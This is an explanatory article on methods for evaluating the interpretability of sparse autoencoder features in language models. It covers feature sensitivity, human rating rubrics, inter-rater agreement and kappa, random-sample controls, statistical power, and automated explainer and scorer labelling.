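Some features fail to fire on texts that look just like the ones that activate them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* measured this without using labels. For each feature, the researchers gave a language model 15 short snippets that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. The model wrote ten new texts with the same properties, and the feature's sensitivity was the share of these texts that activated it.

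The texts imitate a feature's examples, so the study does not directly test labels. The researchers had tried adding machine-written labels to the instructions, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they concluded that some labels were too general.

One study sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for the model Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 remained after filtering. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of those also had high sensitivity, but 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts used to test them, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Automated tests can easily miss this because, as Paulo and colleagues note, random texts are so varied that they seldom contain near misses.

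To test whether the language model had written bad imitations, annotators compared new texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each new text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of texts that did activate their feature. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated to the examples.

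If people can't tell the texts that a feature fires on from the texts it doesn't fire on, no label they write will have high precision on such texts, however carefully they choose the examples. One known cause is that a more specific feature fires in place of a general one, as when a feature for algebra fires and the one for mathematics does not. The problem is also worse in larger dictionaries. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire.

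These figures cover only features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their shortened snippets. This filter favours common features that need little context, and it excluded a larger share of features in the larger dictionaries.

The researchers acknowledge that about 30% of the generated texts have five or fewer tokens before the word meant to activate the feature. This is a flaw because a feature can respond only to that word and what comes before it. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but they failed more often than texts with a longer lead-in. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero despite automated scores above 0.9, and for three of them the cause may be that the texts began with the target word.

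## How people label and rate features, and how their judgements are checked

Two people may label or rate a feature differently even when they see the same fair set of examples. Researchers try to limit these differences by deciding in advance what to show raters, which questions to ask them and what information to withhold.

For feature 7,012, the hypothetical currency feature, a careful procedure would go like this:

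1. The rater opens a dashboard, a page that shows texts on which the feature fires, with the active tokens highlighted. The page doesn't show where the feature came from or why anyone chose it.
2. The rater looks for a pattern and writes it down, for example "currency symbols".
3. The rater scores how well the pattern fits the examples, or simply answers whether the feature is interpretable.
4. A second rater does the same without seeing the first rater's answers.
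5. The researchers measure how often the two agree. Only then do they combine the answers, by averaging them or by having the raters discuss the features on which they differ.

A rater who sees the label "currency symbols" before the examples may notice mainly the examples that fit it. If raters talk to each other before they score, they will probably agree more often, but their agreement will no longer show that the procedure is repeatable.

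Hiding a feature's source from raters (blinding) protects against labelling bias. Researchers who have spent months on a training method would like its features to look good, and a rater who knows a feature has a large effect on the model may try harder to find meaning in it.

### A rubric with 14 points

Bricken and colleagues gave their rater a written rubric. The rater interprets the feature, then awards points for that interpretation. The table shows how two labels for feature 7,012 might score under the rubric. The scores are invented and assume a rater who has seen only texts that activate the feature.

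| Question | Points available | "currency symbols" | "anything to do with money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next fit it? | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| If some of those next tokens don't fit, is there a clear gap in strength between them and the ones that do? | 0–1 | 0 | 0 |
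| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 11 |

The maximum is 14, because the one-point question applies only when the question before it has already cost the rater points.

The researchers considered a feature "quite interpretable" if it scored above 8, a threshold they call very subjective. The second label would pass easily, despite its precision of 0.10. The score is reasonable as a rating of the feature, since feature 7,012 is easy to describe, but it is a weak check on the label because excessive breadth lowers it by at most three points.

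The procedure was more careful about weak activations. The team had noticed that many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples, so they divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from these. The rater then scored separately how well each interval's examples fitted the feature's overall interpretation. Examples from the stronger intervals fitted better than those from the weaker ones.

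The rater, who had also helped to write the rubric, scored 412 intervals from the 162 features and neurons. The median score for intervals from features was 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. A gap that large is hard to explain by one person's generosity. The 12 is harder to interpret because it depends on what one person considers consistent and specific. There were also fewer than 412 independent judgements, since all the intervals of a feature share one interpretation.

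The rater was blinded, presumably to whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. This would have been only partly effective, because a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text is easy to recognise as a neuron.

One early reader complained that the description of the rating process was vague. The reader accepted that the features were much more interpretable than neurons but was unsure how useful the interpretations were in absolute terms. The rubric in an appendix addresses part of the complaint, and having a second person rate the same features would have helped with the rest.

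### Who rates which features

A single rater applies one standard throughout, but without other raters nobody can tell how unusual that standard is. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) divided the rating among several people when they tested whether the features of a new design, the gated autoencoder, were as interpretable as those of the standard one.

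For the model Pythia-2.8B, both designs were trained at 15 places in the network, giving 30 dictionaries. Each of five raters scored one feature from every dictionary, for a total of 150 features. For Gemma-7B, there were 12 places and seven raters, one of whom did a double share, for a total of 192 features. The raters saw the features in random order. For each one, they decided whether they could explain its behaviour, particularly on its strongest examples, wrote down any explanation they had, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

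The dashboards didn't show raters which design, layer or part of the network each feature came from. However, the researchers report that, because of a debugging problem, raters scored the features from Gemma's attention layers separately and so knew which part of the network these came from. Raters still didn't know which features were gated, so this probably had little effect on the main comparison.

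Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. They compared each gated feature with the standard feature that the same rater had scored from the same place. A strict rater gives both features lower scores, so strictness mostly cancels out of the difference. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that gated features were at least comparable to standard ones, but could not say whether gated features were better.

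This design is good for comparing two dictionaries but less good for estimating what share of features is interpretable, because a rater's strictness doesn't cancel out of that share. The ratings also can't show how often two people would agree, since, judging by the numbers, only one person rated each feature.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, compared three designs, again using both human raters and automated scores, and found that randomly chosen features were about equally interpretable in all three. They also found that, in one design, features active on more than 10% of tokens tended to be harder to interpret. Fewer than 0.06% of features are that active, or fewer than 79 in a dictionary of 131,072. A random sample of 200 would probably include none of them, so its ratings would provide very little information about these features, even though each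 is active on a large share of text.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) drew 30 live features at random from each of their dictionaries, which covered different layers, and judged whether each feature was interpretable. Their dashboards showed each feature's strongest examples, examples from randomly chosen ranges of activation, the next tokens the feature favours, and the earlier tokens that contributed to its activation.

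Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the share of sampled features judged interpretable ranged from 60% (18 of 30) to 97% (29 of 30) and averaged 80%. Sampling each layer separately revealed this variation, but each layer's figure is rough. For example, a result of 18 out of 30 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Kissane and colleagues note that the samples are small and that human judgement may be flawed.

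The 80% figure can't be compared directly with results from the gated study or the 14-point rubric, because the raters saw different evidence and answered different questions. A "maybe" in one study might also have been a "yes" in another.

A team with a limited budget has to choose between rating more features and rating some of them twice. With 200 ratings, it can rate 200 features once, which gives no measure of agreement, or 100 features twice. It can also rate 160 features once and 20 twice, but an agreement figure based on 20 features is very imprecise. Some researchers have hired crowdworkers to rate the features of a circuit, which makes more ratings affordable but adds errors that the team has to measure.

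### Cohen's kappa

When two people rate the same features, the percentage they agree on can be misleading. Suppose two raters judge the same 200 features and each calls 180 of them (90%) interpretable.

| | B: interpretable | B: not interpretable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretable | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| A: not interpretable | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 features, or 85%. But if each had picked 180 features at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

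Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that the raters could have reached:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low because, of the 35 features in the table that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only five. The two raters would therefore produce very different lists of uninterpretable features.

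Kappa depends on the mix of features as well as on the raters. If each rater had called half the features interpretable and they had still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.70. When nearly all the features are interpretable, a few disagreements are enough to produce a low kappa, because there are so few uninterpretable features for the raters to agree on. A study should therefore report percentage agreement along with kappa, and preferably the full table of both raters' judgements.

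For ratings on a scale, such as one to five, a weighted kappa gives small disagreements less weight than large ones. With quadratic weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

### Two researchers and 40 features

*From Input to Output* is one of the few studies of features with available kappa values. It describes an automated system that writes three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. One feature activates on text about tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu.

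Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders independently checked the descriptions of 40 features without seeing the system's own scores. They rated from one to five how well the descriptions fitted each feature's inputs and outputs, and how plausible the proposed connection between them was. A plausibility rating of four or five counted as a pass. They also classified the relation between input and output as "equivalent" (the same concept), "shift" (different concepts with a clear connection) or "break" (no established connection).

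| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, pass or fail | 92.5% (37 of 40) | 0.826 |
| Plausibility, five-point scale | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (quadratic weights) |
| Relation between input and output | 70% (28 of 40) | 0.576 |

The first row is strong evidence that these two people apply the same standard of plausibility. However, the choice of features raised the kappa. The researchers deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores from the system, so both passes and failures were common. The kappa implies a chance agreement of about 57%, as expected if each rater passed roughly 70% of the features. If each had passed 90%, the same 37 agreements would have given a kappa of only 0.58. The sample is also so small that two more disagreements would have lowered kappa from 0.83 to about 0.71.

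The raters agreed less about how inputs and outputs relate, and the kappa for this judgement implies a chance agreement of about 29%. Two people who use three categories in the same proportions agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these two must have used the categories in different proportions. For example, one of them may have been more willing to treat two related concepts as the same.

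One of the paper's main findings is that 70.7% of 215 features have inputs and outputs that are not equivalent. The researchers used the same three categories for that count, with a language model's help. If two experienced people differ on three features in ten, the percentage partly depends on who does the classifying.

### A 97% match and a correlation of 0.74

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used human judges to check whether a language model could replace them. The paper proposes a way to train dictionaries with fewer overlapping features, and the researchers wanted to confirm that the features remained interpretable. They scored each feature automatically by having one model describe it and another, GPT-5-mini, use the description to predict which of 15 new texts would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions.

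Three annotators recruited at a university did the same task as the model for 30 features. For each feature, they saw the same examples as the model, wrote a description of at most 30 words, and predicted which of the same 15 new texts would activate the feature. Each annotator made 450 predictions.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that match the model's | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
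| Correlation with the model's scores | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

People can match a model almost perfectly on single yes-or-no predictions and still have a correlation of only 0.74 with it, because the correlation compares the scores of whole features. It is high only if the features that get high scores from the model also get high scores from the person.

Jin and colleagues report average automated scores of about 0.92 for these kinds of dictionary, which is close to 14 correct predictions out of 15. Scores can't go much higher, so most features probably have similar scores. A match of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. When two people, or a person and a model, disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right, so each disagreement raises one score for that feature by one fifteenth relative to the other. Here is an invented set of 30 features with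 exactly 12 disagreements.

| Model's correct predictions | Features | Person has one fewer | Person has the same | Person has one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 14 of 15 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 13 of 15 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.70, although 438 of the 450 cases (97.3%) match. Each of the 12 disagreements is as large as the difference between a typical feature and a slightly better one. If the model had instead got 15, 10 and 5 predictions right for the three groups, the same disagreements would have given a correlation of 0.99.

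The check is good evidence that the model's average score is close to what people would get, since 12 disagreements can change an average over 450 predictions by at most 2.7 percentage points. It is weaker evidence that the model can pick out the better of two good features. It also can't confirm small differences between dictionaries, such as the 0.3 points between the new method and the design it builds on. The researchers claim in their abstract that the new method improves interpretability, but when they discuss these scores, they say it has no significant effect.

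### Errors that raters share

The same numbers show that a person and the model can agree and still be wrong. If the 30 features were typical, the model got about 8% of its predictions wrong, or 36 of 450. A person who disagreed with the model on only 12 predictions could have been right on at most 12 of those 36, so the two must have made the same mistake at least 24 times, which is two thirds of the model's errors.

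Some of these mistakes may not have come from the descriptions, because features sometimes fail to activate on texts that anyone would expect to activate them. Others probably arose because the annotators and the model wrote their descriptions from the same highlighted examples, so none of them saw the kinds of text that those examples lacked. Adding a fourth annotator with the same examples would not expose this problem, but giving each annotator different examples might.

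Even complete agreement between raters doesn't show that a pattern means anything. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for neurons. Researchers can check for this problem by including items that ought to fail, such as random directions or random sets of texts, and seeing how often raters pass them.

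We also can't infer anything about features outside the sample from agreement on 40 features. *From Input to Output* selected its 40 from a pool of 250, spreading them across high and low scores. This is a sensible way to test whether raters can tell good descriptions from bad ones, but the share of the 40 that passed doesn't estimate the share that would pass in the pool, let alone in the dictionaries, which have about 16,000 features each.

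A random sample would give a fair estimate of the share of good descriptions but a poor test of agreement. If 95% of descriptions were good, 40 random features would include only about two bad ones. To measure both, a study needs either two samples or one that overrepresents likely failures by a known amount, so that the researchers can correct for it.

### Testing a person's label with a program

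For some labels, researchers can replace the second rater with a simple program that detects what the label describes. They can then compare the program's output with the feature's activity on every token of a large text, including tokens where the feature is inactive.

Bricken and colleagues compared a program's output with the activity of a feature they had labelled "base64", after a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The correlation was only 0.38. They attribute this mainly to the program, which also responded to hexadecimal strings, another way of writing data, which has its own feature.

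The label was also too broad. The dictionary had three features for base64. The one tested responds mostly to the letters in base64 strings, the second mostly to the digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. Two raters who looked only at strongly activating examples of the first feature could easily have agreed on "base64" and missed the distinction.

Kissane and colleagues tested a feature labelled as firing when a word that was earlier followed by "board" appears again. In "blackboard: shared black", for example, it fires on the second "black", and the model then predicts "board". They used a program to check text for this pattern. The program nearly always found it when the feature was strongly active, but the weakest activations included some where the pattern was absent.

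In a million tokens, the program also found 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature did not fire. The researchers read all 68 and decided that "board" was not a sensible continuation in any of them, often because the text made another word more likely. This is a plausible defence of the feature, but it changes the label. Under the new label, the feature fires when "board" followed the word earlier and is also likely to follow it again. The program can't test the second condition, so a person has to judge it.

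Programs like these are practical only for labels with a simple definition, such as a writing system or a repeated word. Nobody can write a short program that recognises every text about deception, so a person or a language model still has to read the texts to check a label like that.

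## Comparing the labelled features with a random sample

Researchers can check whether the features they chose resemble the rest of the dictionary by labelling a random sample with the same procedure and comparing the two groups. If the chosen features average 80 out of 100 and the random ones average 55, researchers should not expect the whole dictionary to average 80.

A team that has picked 100 features for their effect on some task would proceed like this:

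1. The team writes down the sampling frame, for example every feature in the dictionary that fired at least 20 times in a stated million tokens. The chosen features have to meet the same condition.
2. A program draws 100 features from that list at random, before anyone has looked at them.
3. The team shuffles the two groups together and replaces each feature's number with a code, so that raters can't see which group it belongs to.
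4. Raters label and score all 200 features by one protocol, using examples selected from the same text in the same way.
5. The team decodes the groups and reports the difference between their average scores, with a confidence interval.

The random features come from the same dictionary as the chosen ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) uses a different control, artificial random features, to test whether trained dictionaries are better than chance.

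Raters will find some of the random features baffling, and a team may want to replace them with clearer ones. That would make the random sample another hand-picked group, so a feature that nobody can describe has to stay in the sample with its low score.

Shuffling the two groups of features together hides where each feature came from, and it also means that raters judge both groups against the same background. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments on the biases that arise when one kind of case is very common or very rare. Participants classified images of white blood cells in blocks where 10%, 50% or 90% of the cells were of a type called blasts. A rater who sees only handpicked features, nearly all of them clear, faces a similar imbalance.

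Labelling features in random order also helps reduce what *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) calls availability bias, the tendency to reuse a recent label. Labelling ten features in a row from the same circuit would encourage this bias.

Even with codes, raters may recognise the chosen features by their subject matter. At the end, the team can ask them to guess which group each feature came from. Many correct guesses would suggest weak blinding, although raters may also guess correctly because they expect chosen features to be clear.

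### Random features, grammar features and biography features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest published comparison of this kind. The researchers studied the small language model Pythia-70M, with dictionaries of 32,768 features for several places in each layer. To find the features behind particular behaviours, they ranked features by indirect effect, which is how much the model's output changes when one feature's activation changes.

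One behaviour was choosing the right verb after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". The other was sorting biographies by profession, using a classifier built on the same model. For each behaviour, the researchers took the 30 features with the largest estimated effects. They also sampled features uniformly at random, and repeated both steps with neurons.

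For each feature, crowdworkers saw a page that listed the tokens on which the feature fired most strongly and the next-token predictions that changed most when the researchers removed it. Example texts appeared below, with darker shades of blue marking stronger activations. The crowdworkers wrote a description of the feature, then rated its interpretability and the complexity of its meaning from 0 to 100. The average interpretability ratings were as follows.

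| How the researchers selected them | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Top 30 for verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Top 30 for classifying biographies | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Someone who rated only the biography features and assumed they were typical would overestimate the average rating by nearly 29 points. With the grammar features, the same assumption would lead to an error of less than 10 points. The errors differ even though both groups came from the same model and selection method, so a team can't reuse a correction from another task and has to draw its own random sample.

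The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The classifier had learned from biographies of male professors and female nurses, and many features in its circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, which are easy to describe. The grammar circuit relies on features that detect whether a noun is singular or plural, or where a clause begins. Marks and colleagues noticed that annotators often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. That habit could have lowered the grammar features' ratings, or it could have led annotators to write wrong descriptions and rate them highly, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

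The researchers recruited the crowdworkers from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, and describe its members as machine learning researchers interested in that field. They acknowledge that this influenced the results and expect that a random sample of people would have given more varied ratings. It probably affected the gaps between groups less than the scores themselves, provided the same people rated every group.

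Marks and colleagues don't report the size of the random group, the number of raters, the uncertainty of the averages, or whether raters knew which group a feature came from. They call the sample uniform but don't say which set of features it was drawn from, although only 12% to 45% of the features in each dictionary fired at least once in a test batch of 512 tokens.

If the random group also had 30 features, and the ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their average ratings would be about 13 points. The 29-point gap for biographies is much larger than that, so it is likely to be real, but the 10-point gap for grammar could be due to chance.

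More recent studies, including *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, have used the same design with language models as raters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) looks at features that stop firing when a model receives two concepts together instead of separately. For each layer, the researchers used the same automated procedure to score up to 100 of these lost features, up to 100 that kept firing and up to 100 random ones. The differences between the group averages were often within the error bars.

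### Clearer features or more generous raters

Features chosen for labelling can get higher ratings than random ones because they really are easier to describe. In that case, the ratings are correct for those features, and selection bias arises only if someone generalises them to the whole dictionary.

Alternatively, the raters may have known which features were chosen and why. The annotation guide warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever agrees with one's existing beliefs. A rater who knows that a feature helps to classify biographies may look for professions and gender, and stop after finding a few examples of each. This labelling bias makes the ratings too high even for the chosen features.

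The neurons provide some indirect evidence about which explanation fits the crowdworkers' ratings. The chosen neurons scored about the same as random neurons, 2 points lower for grammar and 3 points higher for biographies. If knowing that something belonged to a circuit had made raters more generous in general, the chosen neurons should have scored higher too. This suggests a real difference between the features. It isn't conclusive, because a hint may help a rater see a pattern in a fairly clear feature but not in a neuron that responds to many unrelated things.

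An automated scorer that receives no information about why a feature was chosen works like a blind rater. Paulo and Belrose used one to compare features that reappear when a dictionary is retrained with features that do not. The features that reappeared more often scored higher on average, although many of the others were still quite interpretable. The scorer's input did not show which features had reappeared, so the difference in scores must come from the features or their examples.

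To separate the two explanations, researchers can have two groups of raters each rate both kinds of feature. Blind raters see only the codes. Informed raters are also told, truthfully, whether each feature is random or comes from a circuit, and what the circuit does. The groups must contain different people, because a rater can't forget a hint, and researchers should assign people to them at random. Here are invented results for the share of features that raters call interpretable.

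| | Blind raters | Informed raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen features | 60% | 75% |
| Random features | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | 10 points | 25 points |

The 10-point gap among blind raters reflects a difference between the features. The information given to the other raters added 15 points. A study that used only informed raters would have attributed all 25 points to the features.

The extra 15 points may be justified. Someone who knows that a feature comes from a grammar circuit may correctly notice that it fires on plural nouns, where a blind rater sees only a list of unrelated words. The researchers can check this by testing how well both sets of labels predict the feature's activity on new text. Knowing the feature's source helped if the informed raters' labels predict better, but if they are no more accurate, it only made those raters more confident.

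Another way to measure the bias is to tell some raters that random features belong to the circuit. Any increase in the ratings must then come from the false hint. The raters would have to agree in advance that some of the information might be untrue.

### How many features a comparison needs

Suppose raters would call 70% of chosen features and 50% of random features interpretable if they could rate an unlimited number of each. A small study may miss this difference by chance. A study's power is its probability of finding a statistically significant difference, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

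For two groups of equal size, with true shares p₁ and p₂ and an average share of p̄, a standard formula gives the number of features needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power. With shares of 0.7 and 0.5, the first term is 1.96 × √0.48 = 1.36 and the second is 0.84 × √0.46 = 0.57. The square of their sum is about 3.72, and dividing by 0.2² = 0.04 gives 93 features per group.

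The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks. In this table, the true share for random features is always 50%.

| True share for chosen features | Features per group for 80% power | Power with 30 per group | Power with 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 388 | 12% | 29% |
| 70% | 93 | 35% | 83% |
| 80% | 39 | 69% | over 99% |

With 30 features per group, a team has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 20-point difference. Having three people rate each feature would make its rating more reliable, but the team would still have only 30 features per group.

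When a small study finds a significant difference, it probably overestimates the size of that difference. If 15 of 30 random features are interpretable, the difference is significant only when at least 23 of the 30 chosen features are interpretable, a gap of 27 points. If the true gap is 20 points, any significant result will therefore overstate it.

The two-by-two design needs even more features, because it estimates a difference between two gaps. Detecting the invented example's 15-point influence with 80% power would take roughly 320 features in each of the four cells. Having blind and informed raters judge the same features would reduce that number, since much of the variation between features would cancel out.

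These calculations treat the chosen features as a sample too, which is appropriate for asking whether circuits generally contain clearer features. If the team only wants to know how badly one particular subset misrepresents its dictionary, it already has a rating for every feature in that subset, so apart from errors in the ratings, the only uncertainty comes from the random sample. If half of 100 random features are interpretable, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

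### "No significant difference"

A study with small samples can easily miss a real difference. Suppose 18 of 30 chosen features and 15 of 30 random ones are interpretable. The 10-point difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +35 points. The interpretable share could still be 30 points higher among the chosen features, so the result is not good evidence that they are no clearer than the rest.

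*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new, more compact type of dictionary with a standard one and a much more compressed one. The researchers sampled 25 features from each. Two language models, which were not told which dictionary each feature came from, rated the features' coherence from one to five. The researchers describe the compact dictionary as "statistically indistinguishable" from the standard one. However, if the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, comparing 25 features with 25 would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.8 points or more, a large gap on a five-point scale.

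The judges' labels show the same problem. The judges labelled all 25 features from the standard dictionary, 24 from the compact one and 21 from the most compressed one. Even the drop from 25 to 21 is weak evidence of a difference, because if the two dictionaries were equally good, all four failures would come from the same dictionary about 11% of the time.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) handles a similar difficulty more cautiously. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, and the researchers tested whether these estimates predict the effect of changing the feature. They drew 20 features at random from a filtered pool of 116, but warned that a correlation near zero in a sample that small could mean either no relationship or a moderate one. For a correlation of zero, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from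 −0.44 to 0.44 with 20 features, and from −0.18 to 0.18 with 116. They therefore based their main result on the entire pool, which also removed the random variation from drawing a sample.

A team that wants to show that two groups are similar should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If half of each group is truly interpretable, the team needs about 525 features per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out differences of more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

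### When to match the random features

Chosen features often fire more frequently than random ones, or come from different layers. Researchers can match the groups by drawing random features that fire as often as the chosen ones and come from the same layers. Whether to match them depends on what the researchers want to find out.

Comparing a group of features with matched random sets helps test whether the group has a special effect on a model. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, named 69 of the 2,048 features in a dictionary after tissue structures that pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. When they removed the named features for one grade pattern, the grading network lost between 49% and 98% of its predictions of that pattern. They then removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched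 to the named set in size and activity. The named set had the largest effect every time. A set no different from the others would come first out of 21 only about 5% of the time.

Without matching, the named features might have come first only because they were more active, since removing very active features can disrupt a network whatever they represent. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a language model, using random features matched on number, layer and eligibility for the experiment. Both studies measure the effects of groups of features, so a single feature could be mislabelled without changing the result.

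Matching can remove the difference researchers are looking for when they estimate how misleading a labelled subset is. Suppose 80% of the frequent features in a dictionary are interpretable, but only 40% of the rare ones are. Suppose also that frequent features make up a quarter of the dictionary but three quarters of the labelled subset.

| Group | Frequent features | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
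| Chosen | 75% | 70% |
| Random, unmatched | 25% | 50% |
| Random, matched on frequency | 75% | 70% |

The unmatched comparison correctly shows that the chosen features are 20 points clearer than the dictionary. The matched comparison is also correct, but it shows only that the chosen features are no clearer than others that fire equally often. A reader who took the matched result as evidence that the subset was representative would overestimate the dictionary's clarity by 20 points. Matching can also move both groups into a range where a difference could hardly appear, as happened when Jedryszek and Crook compared stable and unstable features in a protein model.

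Researchers who want both answers can draw an unmatched random sample and record each feature's frequency and layer. The unweighted average estimates the quality of the dictionary. For the matched comparison, they can give more weight to the random features that resemble the chosen ones. In this example, each frequent feature would get a weight of 3 and each rare one a weight of 1/3. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 25 frequent features, so the weighted average would be less precise. If the matched comparison is important, the researchers can draw extra frequent features and correct for the oversampling when estimating the dictionary's average.

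## How a language model writes a label and another tests it

In automated labelling, one language model, the explainer, writes a label for a feature, and another, the scorer, tests the label by using it to predict where the feature will fire. The label is the scorer's only information about the feature, so better labels should lead to more accurate predictions. How well this test works depends on what the scorer has to predict and which texts it is given.

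### From activations to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this procedure at OpenAI. They applied it to neurons in GPT-2 XL, but it works the same way for sparse autoencoder features. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps:

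1. The researchers run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and record each neuron's activation on every token.
2. For one neuron, a program finds the five excerpts with the highest activations.
3. The explainer, GPT-4, receives these excerpts as a list with one token and its activation on each line, and writes a short description.
4. The scorer, also GPT-4, receives the description and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
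5. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

For feature 7,012, the hypothetical currency feature, the list in step 3 would give "to" and "950" a zero and "£" a high value. Lee and colleagues note that this format needs about four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard for a person to follow. They tried four simpler formats, including plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. Five of the researchers rated the labels from one to five without knowing which format had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average rating was 3.49 for the original format and 4.31 for plain text with a list. With GPT-4, the ratings were 4.37 and 4.40, a difference well within the margin of error, so the format seems to matter mostly for weaker explainers.

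Paulo and colleagues use a similar format, putting markers around the active tokens and listing their activation strengths after each example. They ask the model for one concise description of the pattern and tell it to ignore uninformative examples. Asking it to reason step by step first did not noticeably improve the labels.

OpenAI reported in its 2023 announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Paulo and colleagues later compared labels for 100 features and found little difference on most tests between human labels and those from the open model Llama 3.1 70B. The median fuzzing score was 0.75 for human labels and 0.76 for the model's. Human labels did better on simulation, the test in steps 4 and 5, with a median of 0.36 against 0.29.

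### Simulation: predicting every token

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a, taken over all the tokens in the test texts:

score = Cov(s, a) / (σₛ × σₐ)

Here σ is a standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, so the predictions don't have to match the feature's scale.

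The five sentences that introduced feature 7,012 contain 42 tokens if each word, number, symbol and full stop counts as one. Four of the sentences are about sums of money and one is about the € key on a keyboard. The feature is strongly active on "£", the first "€" and "¥", weakly active on "rupees" and inactive everywhere else. Suppose the scorer predicts 1 for every token that fits the label and 0 for the rest.

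| Label | Tokens that the scorer marks | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| "pound signs" | £ | 0.64 |
| "currency symbols" | £, both € signs, ¥ | 0.85 |
| "anything to do with money" | £, the first €, ¥, rupees, rent, fine, costs, paid | 0.60 |

The best label scores highest, and the broad one loses points for marking words such as "rent". But a broad label can lose points only for words that appear in the test texts. Without the keyboard sentence, "currency symbols" would score 0.99, because no other test text shows that the feature ignores symbols without an amount. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the work of Paulo and colleagues, made the same objection in a July 2024 post.

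People can rate a label highly even when its simulation score is low. Lee and colleagues selected neurons whose original explanations had scored above 0.35, then had GPT-4 explain them again. People rated the new explanations above 4 out of 5 on average, but the average simulation score was only about 0.23. The scorer was a version of GPT-3.5, and a stronger model might have predicted better. People also had an easier task, since they judged whether a label suited activations they could see, while the scorer had to predict a number for each token.

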